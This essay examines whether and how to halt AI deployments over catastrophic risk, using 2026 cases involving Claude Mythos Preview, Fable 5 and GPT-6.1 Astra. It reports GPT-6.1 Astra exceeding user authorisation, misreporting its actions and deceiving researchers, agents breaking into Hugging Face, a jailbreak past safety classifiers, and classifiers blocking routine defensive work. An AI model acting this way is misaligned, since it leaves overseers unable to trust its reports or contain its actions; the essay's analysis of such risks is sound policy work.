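# Whether to halt an AI model deployment over catastrophic risk, and what stopping it costs

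## What does it mean to halt a deployment?

Halting an AI model's deployment means keeping the model from people who could otherwise use it. The developer may withhold it after training, suspend it while it is in service or withdraw it altogether, and a government or a court may order the developer to do so. Companies have done this for ordinary reasons. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that neither had been out long enough for many businesses to build on it. The choice is harder when the model has many users and the reason for stopping it is catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass deaths or harm on that scale, such as the collapse of critical systems like power or water, or a lasting loss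 of human control over AI.

Someone may raise such a danger before release or long after it. O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons why tests before release cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. Tests miss things, partly because a released model interacts with people and systems that are not present in a laboratory. Users also learn to get more out of a model than its maker did, for instance by connecting it to other software or having it do a long task in many steps. A model that passed its tests can therefore become more dangerous even if nobody changes it.

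Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Engineers at water utilities want it because it would help them repair weak points in the programs that run their pumps. But an attacker could use the same skill to shut the pumps down. The company's options depend first on who has the model and in what form.

### Who has the model, and who can take it back

The company that builds a new model usually uses it first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first and some never to be released, because a model that automates AI research gives its developer a growing lead that the developer may prefer to keep. The result is an internal-public gap, the difference in capability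 between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of internal use as limited.

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally. Whether a legal order against "deployment" would cover that use depends on the wording. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some proposed, and found that in most of them "deployment" could include more than public or commercial release.

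A limited release gives access only to a vetted group. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of partners who defend software against attack, while Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Safeguards are measures that keep a deployed model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering users' requests. The company with the water model could likewise give it only to utilities and the firms that write their software.

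The public mostly uses AI models through servers that the developer controls. A person types into an app, or a customer's program sends requests through an API (an interface between programs), and the server sends back only the answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them a copy.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, gives the model to anyone who downloads them. They can run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this lets researchers with little money build on models they could never have trained, and lets organisations with sensitive data keep that data on their own systems. Publishing the weights also lets people remove the model's safeguards.

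As long as the weights stay on machines the developer controls, it can cut off access for staff, partners or the public, but it cannot take back what they have already received from the model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained and circulated the design of a dangerous pathogen. Closing the account or the whole service may prevent another case, but the design would still be in circulation. Code that a model wrote for its developer also stays in the company's systems after staff lose access to the model.

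Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off users' access. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it and post it elsewhere. A repaired version helps only where users choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself, yet it concludes that warning levels for dangerous capabilities should be more conservative when the developer plans to publish the weights. Theft would have much the same effect as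 publication, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

All this favours what the field calls staged release. The water company can start with the utilities, then open its servers to the public, and decide last whether to release the weights, because it cannot undo that step.

### Measures short of shutdown

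There is a range of smaller steps between full release and switching a model off. The usual scheme for classifying them comes from O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They sorted what they called "deployment corrections" into five groups, drawing on an earlier list of safety controls and on how cybersecurity teams respond to a break-in.

| Group | What the developer does | Example with the water model |
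|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Bars certain people, or admits only those on a list | Only staff of registered utilities can log in |
| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of requests, outputs, users or applications | An account can submit 20 programs a day, too few to scan a whole country's plants |
| Limits on features | Removes or filters part of what the model can do | The model may describe a flaw, but a filter blocks code that exploits it |
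| Limits on uses | Forbids some applications, or offers a narrower model | Customers may not connect the model to pumps in operation |
| Shutdown | Takes the model out of service | The company pulls the model from the market |

A company can shut down a model in several ways. It can withdraw the current version from the market, along with older versions if they may have the same fault. It can cut power to the machines running the model. It can destroy the model and everything associated with it, or bar its return until an independent review approves. A company can reverse a withdrawal the next day, but not the destruction of every copy.

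A company can combine restrictions from different groups. In one imagined case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, which lets users run the model as an agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps by itself. Journalists then discover that such agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had already approved, such as emergency services, so all customers keep some access and the approved ones see no disruption. It lifts the limit some months later, once it has identified the culprits and tightened its controls.

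Limiting a model to approved users halts it for everyone else, and it takes preparation. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer that cannot tell its users apart has fewer options than the table shows, and one that has published the weights has almost none, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) adopts the five groups and lists as unsolved how to shut a model down without greatly disrupting the services that depend on it.

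### What a halt might prevent, and what it might cost

Suppose the water model is now open to the public through the company's servers, and the adviser writes out the worry in full. An attacker finds a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and has the model find a flaw in a widely used pump controller and write a program to exploit it. The attacker then reaches a large city's controllers over the internet and damages the pumps so badly that the city has no clean water for weeks. This step-by-step account of how the deployment would lead to a specific harm is called a harm pathway. It is useful because people can check the steps. For example, an engineer can find out whether the controllers are reachable from the internet and whether the operators could run the pumps by hand.

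A pathway may hold at every step and still give little reason to stop this model if the attacker could do the same without it. Capability gain is what the model lets someone do beyond what already available tools allow. Anthropic uses the term in a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak scores low if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar term, "marginal risk", for how much a release adds to the risk that society already faces from existing models and other technologies. The report warns that small additions, each acceptable alone, can build up over successive releases into a large increase in total risk. Comparing each model with existing tools makes this increase harder to notice, because every released model becomes one of the tools with which the next is compared.

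If the company withdraws the water model, its users, including both the engineers and the attacker, will look for another. This displacement tends to be greatest when the withdrawn model is only slightly more capable than the alternatives, because users can then find a close substitute.

Meanwhile, the utilities find fewer flaws, and some that they would have repaired stay open. The direct cost of the halt is the benefit lost while the model is unavailable. In this example, the direct cost and the harm pathway concern the same pumps, because the halt takes the model away from both the people who would attack them and the people who would protect them. Second-order costs come from how people, competitors or institutions respond. Utilities that lost a tool overnight may refuse to rely on its successor, and the next adviser may hesitate to write down a danger if doing so could get the company's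 product withdrawn.

### One model or all of them

If the water model is withdrawn, its developer can still use it in-house and train its successor, and rivals can still release their own models. A general pause in AI development would bind many developers at once and cover training as well as deployment, so it raises questions of treaties and enforcement that a single withdrawal does not. Displacement, which can undo a single halt, would matter much less under a pause that every developer observed. A person can consistently favour a general pause but think it pointless to withdraw this model alone, or oppose a pause but want this model withdrawn.

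If the reason for halting one model applies to every model, it is also a reason for a general pause. Anthropic raised this objection to the June 2026 order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company understood the order to rest on a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all models would essentially stop new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, and a supporter of a general pause might welcome that result. But anyone who wants a standard for judging individual models has to be able to name a model that would pass it.

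### Two ways to be wrong

The company may err by stopping a model that would have done no great harm, or by releasing one that does. Drug regulators face the same two errors. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* defines a type I error as approving a drug that lacks safety or efficacy, and a type II error as rejecting one that is safe or effective. The terms "mistaken halt" and "mistaken release" are clearer, because the numbering depends on how the question is framed. An engineer tuning an alarm, for example, would count a needless halt as the false positive, or type I error.

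O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers will pull models needlessly if the threshold for acting is too low, and may fail to prevent a catastrophe if it is too high. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown, so the most likely mistakes do little harm.

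The errors also leave different evidence. If a release leads to disaster, there are victims, and investigators may be able to trace the cause. A mistaken halt leaves nothing comparable, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The standard example is bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a judge who refuses bail cannot see what the defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. Likewise, if the company withdraws the water model and no city loses its water, outside observers cannot tell whether the halt prevented an attack or there was never an attack to prevent.

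Indirect evidence about whether the original fear was justified sometimes turns up. If a rival releases a comparable model and a long period passes without incident, that counts against the fear. It counts only slightly if the feared event is rare, because a release with a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe will turn out well 49 times in 50. The developer may also lift the halt, but by then it will often have added safeguards, as Anthropic did before it restored Fable 5, so a quiet period afterwards reveals little about the model as first released.

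Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) say it is biased toward delaying new drugs. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on a website critical of the agency, the victims of a bad approval are identifiable and the error corrects itself, while the victims of a wrongful refusal remain unknown and nothing prompts a correction. This argument only partly applies to AI. The people who would have gained from a halted model are just as hard to identify, but a mistaken approval corrects itself only if someone can withdraw the product and the harm done in the meantime is bearable. A model can't be withdrawn once its weights are published, and the harm from a catastrophe would not be bearable even if the model could be withdrawn afterward.

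Knowing how a decision turned out is not enough to judge whether it was a good one. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* recounts an argument by Carpenter and Ting, two scholars of the FDA, that a drug's later withdrawal does not necessarily show that the agency erred in approving it, because the review may have had no way to detect the harm. Likewise, a developer can have good evidence for a release that goes badly, or for halting a model that turns out to be harmless.

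## What happened when frontier models were held back or withdrawn?

An early, well-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own copy of the full model in August.

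Three halts in 2026 concerned frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, and much more serious dangers.

| Model | Who decided | Danger named | Form of the halt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Attackers use the model to find and exploit software flaws | Limited release | Nine weeks until the public got a model of the same class, with safeguards |
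| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | A jailbreak opens the model's hacking skills to the public | Suspension three days after release | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model deceives people and acts without permission | Cancellation before release | No release; a later version came out after seven weeks |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company made this decision itself, though it was already discussing the model with US officials. It withheld the model because of the model's skill with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. Many go unnoticed for years because few people have the expertise to find them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026),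 Mythos Preview was better at this work than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic feared that without the necessary safeguards, such a model would make attacks on systems like banks, hospitals and power grids more frequent and more destructive.

Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. It also expected other developers to build similar models before long, so withholding this one could only gain time. Project Glasswing was its plan for using that time. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model at launch to search for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million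 to groups that maintain open-source software.

As evidence of the danger, Anthropic described flaws that outsiders could check. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had repaired all of these flaws before the announcement. For many others not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. The hash lets the company prove later that it had written the description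 by that date, without revealing the flaw now.

Anthropic also compared how often Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, quotes these figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. He remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thinks the caution is warranted. He traces the OpenBSD repair to a public fix dated 25 March and confirms that the code around it was 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl, who were already receiving many good AI-written reports of flaws before the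 announcement.

#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

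Anthropic gave more detail on open-source software because it ran those searches itself. It scanned over 1,000 projects and published figures for each stage between finding a flaw and fixing it.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
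| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that proved both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, which supports the claim about the model's ability better than the raw total does. Six weeks after the announcement, however, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them (last two rows). Anthropic said that most reports were recent and that its count missed patches maintainers had made without a public notice, but it also acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Finding flaws had become fast, but repairing them still depended on people, which limited how much protection each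 week of the halt could provide.

In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to get around the restriction and access the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

#### How the public got a model of this class

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 had them, which supports the argument that withholding the model was a mistake. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had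 safeguards strong enough for a general release.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It judged the safeguards ready after doubling the staff working on them in the month before launch. Its own teams, private firms, and government testers in the United States and Britain had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The work may therefore have been nearly complete on 2 June, but a week is a short time between the two statements.

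The version with fewer safeguards remained available only to vetted users. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into it. So the halt on Mythos Preview ended for most uses after nine weeks, but access to its full hacking capabilities, and those of its successors, still depends on vetting.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

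Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the case for releasing Fable 5 rested on its safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic also set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this band of requests a safety margin. Someone who got slightly past the classifiers was meant to reach only this margin, not the skills Anthropic was trying to restrict.

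Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the classifiers. Their method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic held that the method reached only the margin of what the classifiers blocked, but US officials believed it gave access to the hacking abilities of Mythos itself.

#### How the order came about

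Amazon told Anthropic of the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from raising a false alarm. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

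Officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to help review the finding. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had already been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic widened access to Mythos beyond a list that the administration had approved.

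On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. One legal scholar has called the order's basis in export law very shaky.

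#### The administration's account

Officials describe the order as avoidable. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to get Anthropic to pull the model. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. Another senior official spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several of Fox's sources added that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

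David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest version under his own name. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the public model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks thought the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that if Mythos was a weapon, a bypass that let people operate it could hardly be minor. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying this was what he believed to be true after conversations inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

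In response to Anthropic's complaint that the same standard would stop every new model, an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the danger of a jailbreak depends on how capable the model is, so less capable models with equally weak safeguards could stay on the market. Models at Mythos's level should wait until the government had hardened its own systems, which the official thought could happen within a few weeks.

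The White House may have had a second motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos and about China copying the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks its products in China.

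#### Anthropic's account

People close to Anthropic describe a much shorter warning. They say the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. They add that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. They deny that Amodei was hard to reach or that the company refused to fix anything.

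The two sides contradict each other about the hours before the letter, and most of the people quoted are anonymous. They disagree less about whether Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5, because the denials from Anthropic's side concern fixing the fault. The company kept the model online until the letter came and argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. Anthropic therefore probably declined to withdraw the model, but whether it declined to fix the fault remains contested.

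Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report, ran the same tasks on other models, and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic also found that every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no capability.

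The most useful outside opinion comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle vulnerability reports who sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She concluded in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help, the kind security staff need every day. She thought no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic chose her, and she signed an open letter against the controls, but she had read the evidence and believed no other outside expert had.

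The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with her that there had been no real jailbreak and thought the order foolish, but in *The Once And Future Fable #3* he still held that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He argued that a government needs the power to demand this for a good reason, and that people should give it some deference when it asserts an emergency and examine its claims afterward. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked in a post, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), that a developer that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Kahn also reports suspicions that the order was a punishment, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

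#### How the halt ended

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention hardening government systems, which an official had earlier named as the condition for release.

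Fable 5 returned with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the blocked requests. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without saying how many. *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, in the computer security trade publication CyberScoop, notes that professionals had already complained of Fable 5 blocking routine defensive work, and predicts that the change will make such work even harder. Moussouris later objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

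Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic is the only source for several of the facts that matter most in judging the order, including the test results for weaker models, the 99% figure, and the claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's dangerous skills at once. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be striking support, since the Commerce Department issued the order, but it reached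 the public through Anthropic. Moussouris's reading of the report supports Anthropic's claim that its contents were ordinary, though she does not describe running the comparison herself. The government, for its part, gave Anthropic its evidence only verbally, and the NSA's opinion comes from people who described it to reporters.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The third halt concerned what a model might do on its own, which OpenAI had reason to worry about in the autumn of 2026. In July, its agents had broken into the hosting site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI never named and has since deactivated. At the start of September, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking skills. Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that reached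 the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy.

In a safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and doing only what users had permitted. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. It would have gone into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex to take on more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

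On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the same day that the model had not met its safety standards in internal tests (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to go beyond what users had authorised, and that it reported less accurately on what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes these as results from two evaluations. The Journal also described attempts by the model to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

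The two faults are worse together. If an agent with access to someone's email and files exceeds its instructions but reports this truthfully, the person can notice and undo at least some of the damage. Misreporting removes that check, especially when people supervise the agent less, as they would have with this model. OpenAI named a pattern of behaviour and a standard that the model had failed to meet, but did not publicly describe a particular catastrophe that it expected. Anthropic gave a much more specific account of danger for Mythos Preview.

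After cancelling the public release, OpenAI still planned to study the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model (the version before the final stages of training) for further research, according to a short summary of the Journal's story by Davis (2026).

#### What outside experts thought

Experts who responded through the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli's research suggests that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict, so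 a tendency to overstep could grow when many copies work together.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news but wanted independent oversight, because outsiders could not see how OpenAI had reached it. The company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought governments should set the limits and saw AI companies' talk of slowing down as a distraction from regulation.

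#### The version that came out

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, to paying users in ChatGPT Work and Codex and to developers through the API. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

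EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The company therefore did not treat dangerous skills alone as a bar to release. It added stricter cyber safeguards and, like Anthropic on 30 June, warned that they might interfere with some legitimate work.

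### Whether the halts prevented harm

Mythos Preview offers the best evidence of the three. Glasswing's partners repaired real flaws, which attackers can no longer use against updated systems. But those repairs came from giving defenders the model, which they could also have used under a public release. The halt's added benefit was that attackers, as far as anyone knows, mostly lacked the model in the meantime. That advantage looks valuable because patching is slow. Most of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May still had no known patch, so a public release in April would have given attackers the same search tool while those flaws were open. The number of repaired flaws doesn't show whether any attacker would have used it to cause a disaster.

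Later releases of similar models do not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, in September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. Even if no catastrophe followed, that could be because defenders had already been searching for flaws for months and OpenAI had limited the release.

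Whether suspending Fable 5 prevented harm depends on what Amazon's technique could make the model do. If Anthropic's tests are right, people could have gotten the same results from models that stayed online throughout the 19 days, so the suspension prevented no harm of that kind. If the NSA was right that the guardrails could be removed completely, the order kept one of the strongest hacking tools in existence from the general public until a fix was ready. This disagreement is easier to settle than most about catastrophic risk, because a tester could run the technique on Fable 5 as first released and see whether it then completed attacks that weaker models cannot. CAISI has tested the old safeguards, and its full results would be better evidence than the competing accounts of Friday's phone calls.

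Anthropic developed the new classifier during those weeks, but that does not show that the suspension was necessary, because the company could have trained it while Fable 5 stayed online. Officials would reply that Anthropic had dismissed the problem until they forced it to act, so the question again depends on the disputed conversations of 12 June.

There is even less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the public never used it. It should be compared with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released and which also overstepped and misreported at some rate. The halt prevented whatever additional harm the worse model would have caused. The break-in at Hugging Face makes such harm plausible because agents from the same company acted outside their limits, although those agents ran on other models. Baronchelli, who supported the decision without reservation, said that the information released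 by then did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. If outsiders knew how often GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra failed the two evaluations, and how serious the failures were, they could at least tell whether OpenAI stopped a model that was slightly worse than the one already in use or one that was far more dangerous.

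## When is a harm pathway concrete enough to act on?

US officials and Anthropic could argue about Fable 5 in specific terms because they were considering the same pathway, in which someone uses a jailbreak to get hacking help that weaker models cannot give. They disagreed about one step, which a test could settle. If an adviser writes only that a model "could enable cyberattacks", nobody knows what to test, and no result would show that the adviser was wrong.

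### The links in a pathway

A complete pathway includes who or what acts, what the model adds, which safeguard must fail, what else the actor needs, what harm follows and which of these links the halt would break. Each part should be specific enough for evidence to count against it. Here is the pathway by which an attacker uses the water model to damage a city's pumps.

| Link | In the water example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
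|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | A group that wants to cut off a city's water | Past attacks on utilities; suspicious requests in the developer's logs | No known group has tried |
| What the model adds | It finds a flaw in the pump controller that the group could not find alone | Testers with the model find such flaws, and testers with older tools do not | A free model finds the same flaw |
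| Which safeguard must fail | The filter that blocks code for exploiting flaws | Testers repeatedly get past the filter | Skilled testers fail after long attempts |
| What else the actor needs | A connection to the controllers, and time before operators notice | A scan finds controllers that anyone can reach from the internet | The controllers are on an isolated network |
| What harm follows | No clean water for weeks | Replacement pumps take weeks to arrive | Staff can run the pumps by hand |
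| Which link the halt would break | The group loses the model before it finds the flaw | No comparable model is available | The group already knows the flaw |

The last row matters because a real danger is not always a reason to halt this model. If the group already knows the flaw, withdrawing the model leaves the city exposed and deprives its engineers of a tool that might have helped them find the flaw.

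A harm pathway is concrete enough to act on when a sceptic can tell which link to challenge and with what evidence, and when halting the deployment would break at least one link. Requiring proof of every link is too strict, because often only an attack shows for certain that somebody was willing to carry one out, and the decision-maker would have to wait for the first disaster. Drastic measures should require stronger evidence than mild ones, in line with the thresholds O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

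Researchers usually test one link of a harm pathway at a time and fix the others in advance. They may switch off a model's safeguards or give people a fully equipped laboratory. This makes it easier to see what the model contributes, but the success rate in such a test is not the probability that the whole pathway succeeds.

### Attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the best evidence on what a model can add to a network attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The builders of AISI's earlier test networks had planted a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route and much stronger security.

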